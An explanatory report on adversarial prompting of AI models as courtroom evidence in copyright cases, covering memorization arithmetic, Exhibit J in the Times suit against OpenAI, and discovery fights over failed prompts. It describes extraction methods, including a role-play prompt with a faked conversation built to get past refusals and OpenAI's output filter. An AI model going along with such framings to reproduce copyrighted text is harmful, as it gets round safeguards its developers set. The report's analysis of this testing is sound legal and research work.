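# Adversarial prompting as evidence in lawsuits, and its effect on how AI companies test their models

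## How a model's answers become evidence in a lawsuit

People who sue AI companies often create part of their evidence by typing prompts into the company's model until it produces something damaging, such as a passage from a copyrighted book. They then submit the exchange to the court. This is adversarial prompting when they seek output that the developer tries to prevent or that ordinary use would rarely produce.

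In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The New York Times (2023) attached to its complaint an exhibit in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was given the start of an article and continued it. One prompt was "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included", the opening of a 2020 article about Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. GPT-4 continued with "an obscure iPhone game" and more than 300 further words, reproducing the article nearly word for word. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page about the case, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". The litigants use "regurgitation" to mean a model's output of memorized text, whether or not anyone was trying to extract it.

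Both sides could be right. The newspaper may have worked hard to get the passage, and the model may still have stored it.

### How a model produces text

OpenAI and the Times describe how a large language model works in nearly the same way. The model is a program that predicts which token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. In a September 2026 brief against a group of book authors, OpenAI (2026) used the fragment "drink red wine with" as an example. The model gives each possible next word a probability, say 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the word that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (up to trillions of them) used to compute predictions. This process repeats millions of times on different excerpts. To write, the trained model picks a word,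 adds it to the text so far and predicts again.

The two sides disagree about what a model's weights contain after training. OpenAI told the court that the model "does not store any particular excerpt" during training. In its complaint, The New York Times (2023) alleged that the weights encode retrievable copies of many of the works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 freely downloadable models on 200 books and found both accounts too simple. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but one had memorized some books almost entirely. OpenAI accepts that memorization happens and attributes it largely to repetition. A model trained on thousands of texts that include the Gettysburg Address may memorize it, and the same can happen with a much-quoted page of a novel.

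The same prompt can also give different answers, which matters when those answers are used as evidence. The software that runs a model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Another common setting limits the choice to, for example, the 40 most likely tokens. Output produced by random selection is called stochastic.

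The chance of getting a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. Cooper and colleagues give the arithmetic for a passage of 50 tokens, each with a 90% chance of coming next:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability, it has about a one in 200 chance of producing the whole passage on a given try. For 100 tokens, the chance drops to about 0.003%. Someone who tries the 50-token passage 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once, and a printout of one success looks the same as a printout of a passage the model produces every time. A court that wants to know how often the model reproduces the passage therefore needs to know the number of attempts. One success in 200 can still be good evidence of memorization, because a model almost never gives 50 exact tokens in a row such high probabilities unless it has memorized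 them, but it can be poor evidence that anyone would come across the passage in ordinary use.

Which system the lawyer prompted also matters. A model that has had only its initial training continues whatever text it receives. ChatGPT is a product built around a model that OpenAI has trained further to hold a conversation and to refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI also screens output with a filter, which contains passages that its own tests found the models were prone to regurgitate. Software developers can also reach the models through the application programming interface (API), which offers settings that the chat website lacks, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

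Some chatbots also fetch web pages and give them to the model along with the user's question. These chatbots can copy an article the model never memorized, as the Times pointed out in its complaint.

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) separates memorization, extraction and market substitution, which are often confused in these disputes. Memorization means that the model's weights hold a piece of training data in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces that piece word for word or nearly so. Market substitution means that the copy is close and complete enough that someone would use it instead of paying for the original. A match between output and original does not by itself establish memorization. If a user types "Repeat after me" and then the first sentence of a Harry Potter book, the chatbot will repeat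 the sentence because it was in the prompt. Short matches can also be coincidence, so researchers usually ask for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper wrote the note after current and would-be plaintiffs asked about citing a paper whose main measurements Cooper considers invalid.

### The stages of a lawsuit

The role of a prompted output depends on the stage of the case. According to *Civil Cases*, a guide from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for money or a court order. An output quoted in the complaint illustrates the plaintiff's allegations, and the other side has not yet checked it. The public can read it right away, however, because U.S. Courts says the complaint and nearly all later filings are available through PACER.

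The defendant may then file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint describes no legal wrong, even if every fact in it is true. A few outputs can be enough to defeat this motion. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York oversees the joined suits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2025 he refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights. He relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). He did not have to decide whether those outputs were typical.

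The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and lawyers may question witnesses under oath. In early March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts and outputs behind the Times exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, 2026). Within a week, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the cases, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed its filter (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

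Expert witnesses make prompting more like an experiment. Under the federal disclosure rule (reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 26*), a party must name the experts it may call at trial, and experts hired for the case normally have to give their opinions in a written report. The other side can then attack the choice of works, the settings and the number of attempts.

Either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. Under the rule, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the judge must grant it when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favours the side that asks. To defeat such a motion with a model's output, a plaintiff need only raise a dispute that a reasonable jury could decide either way, not prove the whole case. OpenAI argues that isolated, unintended scraps of copied text do not raise such a dispute.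 OpenAI and Microsoft filed for summary judgment in September 2026, and so did their opponents. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked Stein to find infringement and to reject the companies' main defence. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for his ruling as of November 2.

If a case goes to trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, and the jury decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not. The parties often settle before trial, and a damaging output can then affect the settlement amount even though no court has weighed it.

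### Four claims that one output may support

A lawyer can offer a model's answer in support of at least four different claims:

1. The work was in the training data.
2. The model contains a copy of the work.
3. Real users receive copies.
4. The product is defective, or its maker tested it carelessly.

Plaintiffs often use the same output to support more than one of these claims. The Times offered its GPT-4 outputs as evidence both that OpenAI had trained on its articles and that the model held unauthorized copies of them. Cooper and colleagues point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a finding that a model is such a copy could put the model at risk of destruction. Proof of training may become less important as a case goes on. For the purposes of its motion against the authors, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained some of its models on one or more of their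 books.

Claims about defects and careless testing come mostly from personal injury law, where the plaintiff says a chatbot's answers hurt someone. These claims don't require the answers to have copied anyone's work.

In a hypothetical case, a small newspaper called the *Harbour Gazette* publishes a 600-word article about a ferry collision. Its consultant sends the first 50 words to a bare model 200 times through an API. In one of the 200 attempts, the model reproduces the article's next 80 words exactly.

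An exact match of 80 words of ordinary reporting is too long to be a coincidence, so the passage was almost certainly in the training data. But the developer may have collected it from a dozen blogs that quoted it, without ever copying the *Gazette*'s own page. The model must contain those 80 words in some form, but the test gives no evidence about the remaining 470. The test also doesn't show that readers get the article from the chatbot. A reader who didn't already have the article couldn't type its first 50 words, and the product's filter might have blocked the answer anyway. The *Gazette* would need records of real conversations to show that readers get the article this way.

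Now suppose a reader asks a chatbot with web access to fetch the article, and it prints all 600 words. A real user now has a complete copy that could easily replace a visit to the *Gazette*'s website. But the developer may never have trained the model on the article, and the model may not contain any of it.

Whether the company was careless depends on what it tested before release, what it found, and what it could reasonably have done about it. Neither result settles this, because a careful company can miss one passage out of millions and a company that tested nothing can get a good result by luck.

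In its 2026 brief against the news publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in a sample of 20 million real ChatGPT conversations. It said that experts for some of the publishers sent more than 250 million prompts, using settings unavailable to ChatGPT users, and obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. Even if the defendant's figures are accurate, the models may hold copies that did not appear in the sampled conversations, and the publishers' tests do not show that users receive such copies.

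### Fair use and two open questions

In the United States, fair use is a defence that permits some copying without permission, and the defendant has to prove it. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, though with significant limits. Prompted outputs bear mostly on purpose and market harm, because a model that reproduces articles looks less like a new kind of tool and more like a competitor to the publisher. The Times says the California rulings do not apply to it because the plaintiffs there failed to show that AI outputs competed with their products, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

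Some outsiders want the court to judge training and output separately. The United States (2026) warned in a brief supporting OpenAI that a misunderstanding of fair use could hold back scientific and creative progress. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government wants fair use assessed "use by use", with internal training considered separately from what the public sees. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party, makes a similar distinction. Rijo reports its view that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

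One question is what these demonstrations prove, and for which of the four claims. Another is how the prospect of such evidence affects companies' own testing. Developers attack their own models to find failures, a practice called red-teaming, and the records can look much like a plaintiff's exhibit. OpenAI told the court that it ran internal tests to find the passages its models were most prone to regurgitate and loaded them into its filter. Such a list helps prevent copying, but it is also close to what a copyright plaintiff would most like to obtain in discovery. A company that expects this might test less or write less down, or it might test more so that it can prove it took care when somebody sues.

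## Prompted outputs attached to complaints

The GPT-4 output about Clearview is one of 100 that the New York Times attached to its complaint in the 127-page Exhibit J. For each example, the newspaper printed the prompt, followed by GPT-4's continuation beside the real one, with the matching words in red.

The prompts vary in length. The prompt for the Clearview article had seven words, and the one for an article about Russian bounties on American troops had 21. The prompt for a 2012 article about Apple's factories ran to more than 200 words and broke off mid-sentence. Given the seven-word Clearview prompt, GPT-4 reproduced about 290 words of the article verbatim. The first difference from the original was the omission of a remark that the company had declined to provide a list.

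Other outputs differ more from the original articles. GPT-4 continued an article about "murder hornets" almost perfectly for several paragraphs, up to the words "On a cold morning in early December". The real article then describes a man stepping onto his porch and finding a dead hornet, but GPT-4 described two dozen scientists meeting in an office building in Olympia. A system copying from a web page would be unlikely to replace a real scene with an invented one, so this text probably came from the model's weights, and GPT-4 had probably memorized only part of the article.

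The 100 articles are a tiny share of the more than three million works that the Times has registered. A court can award at most $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the 100 articles could bring in at most $15 million, according to *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4* (2023), a post published on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World the day after the filing. The Times wants billions, so it has to persuade a court that the exhibit is evidence about articles that are not in it.

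### The dispute over "hacking"

In January 2024, OpenAI publicly called regurgitation a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had picked its examples from many attempts, as Fortune (2024) reported. In a court brief the next month, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and that the results took "tens of thousands of attempts". According to the brief, the tester exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and still had to feed in parts of the articles they were trying to reproduce. OpenAI also objected that the Times had not disclosed its settings or whether it had used a system prompt, a separate instruction that tells the model how to behave.

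Two weeks later, the Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the Times said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and argued that it had to because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains on. That description of the prompts is fair for the Clearview one but not for the Apple one, which ran to several paragraphs.

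The Times also used OpenAI's own statements to argue that the company must have known its products were copying articles. OpenAI had told the court that its researchers work hard to reduce regurgitation, and it evidently had records of the Times's attempts.

OpenAI's objections are worth taking one at a time, because they bear on different claims.

**Whether the prompt supplies the answer.** A seven-word prompt cannot contain the 290 words that follow it. The longer prompts don't supply the answer either, because the exhibit compares only the text that comes after the prompt. GPT-4 could not have learned from the Apple prompt that the company employed 43,000 people in the United States and 20,000 overseas. A hidden system prompt would change this only if it contained the article itself. OpenAI's example of such a prompt, "reproduce verbatim text from news articles", is an instruction that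 includes none of the article's text. The full prompts would settle the point, and OpenAI was still asking for them in 2026.

The objection is stronger against the claim that readers use ChatGPT instead of the newspaper, because those readers would first need the article's opening. But seven words are easy to get, since a search result often shows more than that.

**Whether the number of attempts matters.** It hardly matters for memorization. The 290 exact words in the Clearview output are about 390 tokens. Suppose a model had not memorized the article but still gave every correct token a 90% chance, which is far too generous. Its chance of writing the passage would be:

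0.9³⁹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸

Even in 50,000 attempts, a model that had not memorized the passage would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of producing it. GPT-4 had therefore memorized the passage, regardless of how many times the tester tried.

The number of attempts affects how typical the exhibit is, but "tens of thousands" could describe very different tests. If the tester tried 100 articles 500 times each, GPT-4 had memorized part of every article chosen but may have reproduced those parts only rarely. If the tester tried 50,000 articles once each, GPT-4 reproduced one article in 500 on the first attempt and failed on the others. A judge would need to know how many articles were tried, and how many times each, to tell which is closer to the truth.

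A tester's breach of the terms of use doesn't change what the output proves about the model, because the text is the same whether or not the tester had permission. The breach does support OpenAI's point that ordinary customers don't prompt this way. Whether a company can sue outside testers over its terms is a separate question.

OpenAI also cited its terms in answering the Times's claim of contributory infringement, which means helping other people infringe, in this case ChatGPT's users. It said that the terms forbid such copying and that it had no reason to suspect any. It added that the Times, as the copyright owner, had authorized the outputs in the complaint by making them itself. The Times cannot infringe its own copyright, so Exhibit J does not show any user infringing, but it can still be evidence of what a user could get.

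OpenAI made a weaker complaint about the age of the articles, which the Times had published between two and a half and 12 years before it sued. OpenAI called the choice of older articles strategic, because subscribers mostly read recent news. But GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so the model could not have memorized much published after that.

According to OpenAI, the Times got the Exhibit J outputs through the API, not the ChatGPT website. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that feeding lines from articles to ChatGPT no longer worked the day after the filing. It took this as a sign that OpenAI had removed a glitch, but ChatGPT may never have behaved like the API.

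The complaint itself contains some ChatGPT conversations in which the tester asked for an article's opening paragraphs and then repeatedly asked for "the next sentence". This is closer to what a reader without a subscription might try, but it produced much less text. OpenAI says that one of these conversations yielded 105 words from an article of more than 16,000 words, and that the Times rearranged out-of-order quotes to make them look continuous.

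### An early attempt to repeat the test

In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how typical the exhibit was. They collected 99 of the Exhibit J articles, 100 other Times articles old enough to have been in the training data, and 90 articles published after training ended. The last group is a negative control because the models cannot have seen these articles, so any matches show how much overlap occurs by chance.

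Their prompts were much stranger than the Times's. They told the model to play a French student in the year 2079 who has memorized every Times article of the 2020s and must recite one to the country's dictator. In the most elaborate version, they added a fake conversation in which the model had already begun to recite, and gave it the article's real opening. They then measured the longest unbroken run of characters that the output shared with the article. With this version, GPT-4 gave these results:

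| Articles | Average longest match, in characters | Answers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| From Exhibit J | 69.5 | 69% |
| Other Times articles | 30.9 | 4% |
| Published after training | 26.9 | 0% |

Freeman and colleagues could not reproduce the near-exact matches of 2,000 characters that they understood the Times to be claiming. They suggested that OpenAI had since changed the model, or that the Times had used a system prompt or a different temperature.

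The exclusions make the first row hard to interpret. The researchers left out answers in which the model refused or OpenAI's filter blocked the text, which removed more than two thirds of the answers for the Exhibit J articles. The blocked answers were probably the ones with the longest matches, so the average of 69.5 is likely far too low as a measure of what GPT-4 had memorized. The 69% is also hard to interpret, because by then OpenAI had the Times's list of articles and could have added them to its filter.

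The other two rows help OpenAI. On ordinary Times articles, GPT-4's longest match was only four characters longer than on articles it could not have seen, well within the spread of the results. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the Times had chosen its articles selectively, and that models are much more likely to memorize articles that other sites have republished. They also found that OpenAI's models copied less than those of Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, and thought OpenAI's filtering was the likely reason. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and experts in the case have run far larger tests.

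### Summaries, lyrics and pictures

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2023, novelists attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books and argued that ChatGPT could not have written the summaries without training on the books' text. The summaries are weak evidence of training, because a model could learn a novel's plot from reviews and encyclopedia articles. They are even weaker evidence of memorization, since a summary need not share a single sentence with the book. However, the user supplies only a title to get a summary, as an ordinary reader would.

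The court dismissed the *Tremblay* claim over outputs in February 2024 because the plaintiffs had not alleged that any particular output resembled their books. That month, Carrier Management (2024) reported that judges had thrown out some claims over AI outputs for lack of evidence that the outputs resembled copyrighted works.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, filed in October 2023, music publishers asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for song lyrics by title and compared its answers with the real lyrics. Song lyrics make a better test because the title contains almost none of them, so a long match is good evidence that the model memorized the lyrics. A real customer might also make the same request. The publishers then asked for a new song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude gave them much of "American Pie". This suggests that a user who wants something original may get a copy without knowing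 it.

Lyrics are poor evidence of where the developer got the text, though, because many websites reprint them. Despite the outputs, eight publishers failed to get a court order stopping Anthropic from training on their lyrics during the case, according to Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025).

Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025. They prompted its model for characters such as Darth Vader and set the resulting pictures beside their own. Copyright can protect a character as well as a particular picture, so the studios don't need an exact match, and a jury can compare the pictures by eye. The prompt includes the character's name but no description of his helmet or cape, so the model must have learned those in training. It may have learned them from film stills, toys or fan drawings, and the output cannot show which.

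The Midjourney pictures are stronger evidence than Exhibit J of how customers use the product, because typing a character's name is an obvious way to use an image generator. Exhibit J is stronger evidence of memorization, because a long run of exact words almost certainly comes from a copy of the article, while a model can learn to draw Darth Vader without storing any one picture of him.

### What a complaint needs to survive

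To survive a motion to dismiss, a complaint has to make its claim plausible. OpenAI and Microsoft challenged the news publishers' main claim, direct infringement, only by arguing that parts of it were too old, according to the list of claims dismissed in March 2025 in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025). OpenAI's motion, which also accused the Times of hacking, therefore did not challenge most of that claim.

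The outputs mattered more for contributory infringement. In an April 2025 opinion explaining why he kept that claim, Stein relied on the publishers' examples and their allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets' OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025). IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) notes that he mentioned the more than 100 pages of Exhibit J. Because he had to take the facts the Times alleged as true, OpenAI's story about the hired tester could not help the company yet.

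Stein also refused to throw out the older parts of the case. OpenAI had argued that a sophisticated publisher should have noticed the copying earlier. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), Stein found that OpenAI could not point to anything that would have alerted the news organizations at the time.

Stein was less receptive to claims about news summaries. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit publisher in the same group of cases, had complained that ChatGPT produced abridged versions of its articles, and he dismissed that claim for good. In October 2025, however, he let the authors' claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* go ahead.

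Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* explains that the news summaries repeated facts, which copyright does not protect, and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. A novel's plot, characters and themes can be protected, and Stein thought a careful observer could easily find the detailed summary "substantially similar" to the book. He thought the same of ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel. An output can therefore support a claim without copying a single sentence. Exact wording is the best evidence for a newspaper, but a novelist can also use a detailed summary.

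The authors did not attach these outputs to their complaint but supplied them in their reply to OpenAI's motion. Stein considered them because the complaint relied on them. He wrote that it was enough to allege "some outputs" that a reasonable jury could find substantially similar, and he expressed no view on fair use.

Stein's *Opinion & Order* (December 2025), in a suit by the digital publisher Ziff Davis, dismissed two of the claims OpenAI had challenged and part of a third, but let three others go ahead. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025), the ruling allowed claims over infringing outputs and claims for trademark dilution, which is damage to a famous brand. The alleged damage came from outputs that carried the publisher's brand but not its content. To prove this, a publisher needs outputs that put its name on text it never wrote,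 rather than copies of its own text like those in Exhibit J.

Several of these victories did not last. In 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a case about an internet provider. The New York Times acknowledged in June that the decision had changed the law, and asked in its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026) to rewrite its claim against Microsoft to fit the new standard.

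In August, Judge Stein refused to let the news plaintiffs add a new contributory infringement claim. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reported that he considered it too late in the case for a new theory. His orders, reproduced in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), permanently dismissed the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. He also dismissed the trademark dilution claims of the Times and the Daily News. He dismissed Ziff Davis's active claims of both kinds but left it free to bring them again over newer models such as GPT-5.

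The plaintiffs had already agreed to drop the claims that Stein dismissed, so he did not have to decide whether the outputs were good evidence for them. The change in the law still makes the outputs less useful in one respect, because Exhibit J had helped sustain a claim about what users do, and the publishers now need it mainly for claims about what OpenAI and Microsoft did themselves.

A complaint may not need prompted outputs at all. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in 2024 for removing details such as titles and authors' names from articles before training on them. A judge dismissed the case that November for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue (Loeb & Loeb, *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2024). *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) reported that a federal appeals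 court revived the suit on December 4, 2026.

According to Raw Story (2026), a party to the case, the judges accepted that extracting the text without those details involved unauthorized copying, a kind of harm that courts have long recognized. They ordered the lower court to let the publisher amend its complaint and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. If other courts follow this reasoning, a publisher could establish standing by describing how a developer processed its articles, without prompting the model.

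## Disputes over undisclosed and failed prompts

Plaintiffs usually attach to a complaint only the prompts that worked, as the Times did in Exhibit J. AI companies have repeatedly asked courts to order plaintiffs to hand over the ones that failed.

The arithmetic explains why they want them. Suppose a prompt has a probability p of producing a passage on any one try, and each try is independent of the others. The probability that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of at least one success is:

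1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a passage that appears once in 10,000 tries on average, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

A tester who makes 20,000 tries will probably get an output to show the court, even though a user who tried once would almost certainly not get it. The printout proves that the model can produce that output, but not how often it does. If the court also learns that the other 19,999 tries failed, it can estimate the rate at one in 20,000, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly one in 790,000 to one in 3,600.

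A tester may also change the wording, the settings or the article between tries, and each combination has its own chance of success. If the plaintiff discloses a successful prompt and its settings, the company can run that prompt 10,000 times on the same model and measure p. But the company can't tell how many other prompts and articles the tester tried first unless the plaintiff also discloses the failures, or at least a count of them.

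### The two rulings in Tremblay v. OpenAI

Plaintiffs have resisted these requests by claiming that their tests are work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot obtain. Inside Class Actions, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes two levels of protection. The opposing party can get "fact" work product if it has a substantial need for the material and could not get an equivalent without undue hardship. "Opinion" work product, which contains a lawyer's mental impressions and theories, has nearly absolute protection.

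In *Tremblay*, the case in which novelists offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books, OpenAI asked for account information for everyone who had tested ChatGPT for the plaintiffs, all of their prompts and outputs, and records of how they ran the tests. The novelists offered to produce only the full conversations behind the summaries in their complaint. They argued that the rest would reveal their lawyers' thinking and was irrelevant because they planned to prove their case with other evidence.

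On June 24, 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the novelists to hand over everything. According to eDiscovery Today, a blog about electronic evidence, he considered the settings and failed results closer to "bare facts" than to legal opinions. Even if the material did reveal the lawyers' thinking, he wrote, the novelists had waived (given up) the protection by putting many of their results in the complaint. He also found the failures clearly relevant to OpenAI's defence. Finally, the novelists argued that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself, but Illman replied that the company could not repeat their tests without the settings and the exact prompts.

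Defence lawyers welcomed the order. In *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking*, Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock (2024) wrote that plaintiffs who rely on selected results cannot also withhold the negative ones. They hoped to use the reasoning in suits over website advertising.

On August 8, about six weeks after the order was issued, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed it as a misapplication of the law. Lawyers had written the prompts, which contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT", according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*. That made the prompts opinion work product, which limited how far the waiver extended. A party that reveals some fact work product may have to reveal more on the same subject. To obtain opinion work product, the other side must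 show that the lawyer's mental impressions are themselves at issue and that it has a compelling need for the material, and OpenAI had shown neither.

The novelists still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026). OpenAI could therefore rerun the successful prompts but could not find out how selectively the novelists had chosen them.

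Martínez-Olguín's reasoning fits the wording of prompts better than their results. A carefully worded question can reveal what a lawyer suspects and hopes to prove, but a temperature setting or a count showing that 300 of 301 attempts failed reveals almost nothing about either. OpenAI had asked for both the wording and the numbers, though it had a better argument for getting the numbers.

### Concord v. Anthropic

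The US District Court for the Northern District of California took up the question again in May 2025, in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. The publishers had handed over 4,659 records of prompts and outputs, which they said were all the ones they had relied on. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen denied Anthropic's request for the rest in the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025).

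She agreed with *Tremblay* that the failed prompts and their settings were work product, but found waiver a harder question. A party may not use some protected material to support its case and withhold the rest, so the publishers had waived some protection by relying on some of their results. However, the waiver should extend only as far as necessary to remove an unfair advantage.

The publishers alleged that Claude reproduced lyrics easily and on a massive scale. Anthropic argued that these allegations would fail if the publishers had needed "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts" to get the lyrics. Van Keulen answered that the complaint used the outputs only as examples, and that it was too early to know how the publishers would try to prove ease or scale. She also found Anthropic's requests too broad. One covered every prompt the publishers had entered into Claude, whatever they were trying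 to produce.

Her refusal was "without prejudice", so Anthropic could still ask later for the specific facts behind specific contentions. The distinction is sensible, because a publisher that offers one reproduced lyric to show memorization doesn't need to say how many prompts it tried. But if it tells a jury that anyone who asks Claude for lyrics will get them, it is making a claim about frequency, and Anthropic would have a much better argument for seeing the prompts that failed.

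### The prompts behind Exhibit J

OpenAI first asked for the Times's "failed attempts" in 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyer Andrew Gass said the company wanted to know how many tries each example had taken, according to Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit*. The complaint alleged that "minimal prompting" was enough to produce the examples, and Gass understood the Times's theory to be that readers would leave the newspaper in large numbers.

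Katherine Peaslee, for the Times, said the newspaper would not rely on those efforts. She said the issue was how the average user uses ChatGPT, and that negative outputs could not disprove infringement in training. Magistrate Judge Wang denied OpenAI's request at the hearing and issued her written order on September 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Force NYT to Hand Over Reporters’ Notes, Judge Says* (2024).

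Peaslee was right that a failed prompt doesn't show that OpenAI left an article out of its training data. But "minimal prompting" is a claim about effort, and the failed prompts are the best record of how much effort the tester needed. The Times also continued to benefit from the successful prompts, which Judge Stein cited in his opinion seven months later.

OpenAI tried a second time in March 2026 to obtain the exhibit's prompts and the consultant's testimony, according to Bloomberg Law. Published coverage does not make clear whether Wang granted any part of the request.

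Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs discovery. If a party hires an expert for a lawsuit but does not plan to call that expert at trial, the rule normally lets the other side question the expert only in exceptional circumstances, when it has no practical way to get facts on the same subject. The Times could argue that this exception does not apply because OpenAI can test its own models. OpenAI could reply that such tests would not show how the Times chose its 100 examples.

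### Expert witnesses and clients

When an expert is going to testify, however, Rule 26 requires the expert's written report to include the facts or data the expert considered. The rule protects draft reports and most communications between the expert and the lawyers, but not facts or data the lawyers supplied and the expert considered. If a lawyer gives a testifying expert 5,000 prompts and outputs to analyse, the other side should therefore get all 5,000, including the failures. A lawyer can avoid this by supplying only the successes, but then the expert has no basis for saying how often the model copies, and the other side can point this out to the jury.

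In May 2026, a federal court in Connecticut applied similar reasoning in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, where an expert had used AI to narrow down a set of documents. The court held that the other side could obtain the expert's prompts because they were part of the expert's method, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026). That expert used AI only as a research tool. The argument for disclosure is stronger when an expert testifies about what a model produces, because the prompts are then the experiment itself.

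Clients who write their own prompts may get less protection than lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors charged the executive Bradley Heppner with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use it.

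In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled that the government could read the documents, rejecting both protections that Heppner claimed (*Memorandum*, 2026). Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, but Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' conversations and disclose them to others. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff added that if a lawyer had directed the work, Claude might arguably have counted as something like the lawyer's agent.

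Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* attributes the difference between *Tremblay* and *Heppner* to who wrote the prompts. A newspaper reporter who tests ChatGPT out of curiosity, before any lawyer is involved, may therefore create records that OpenAI can later obtain.

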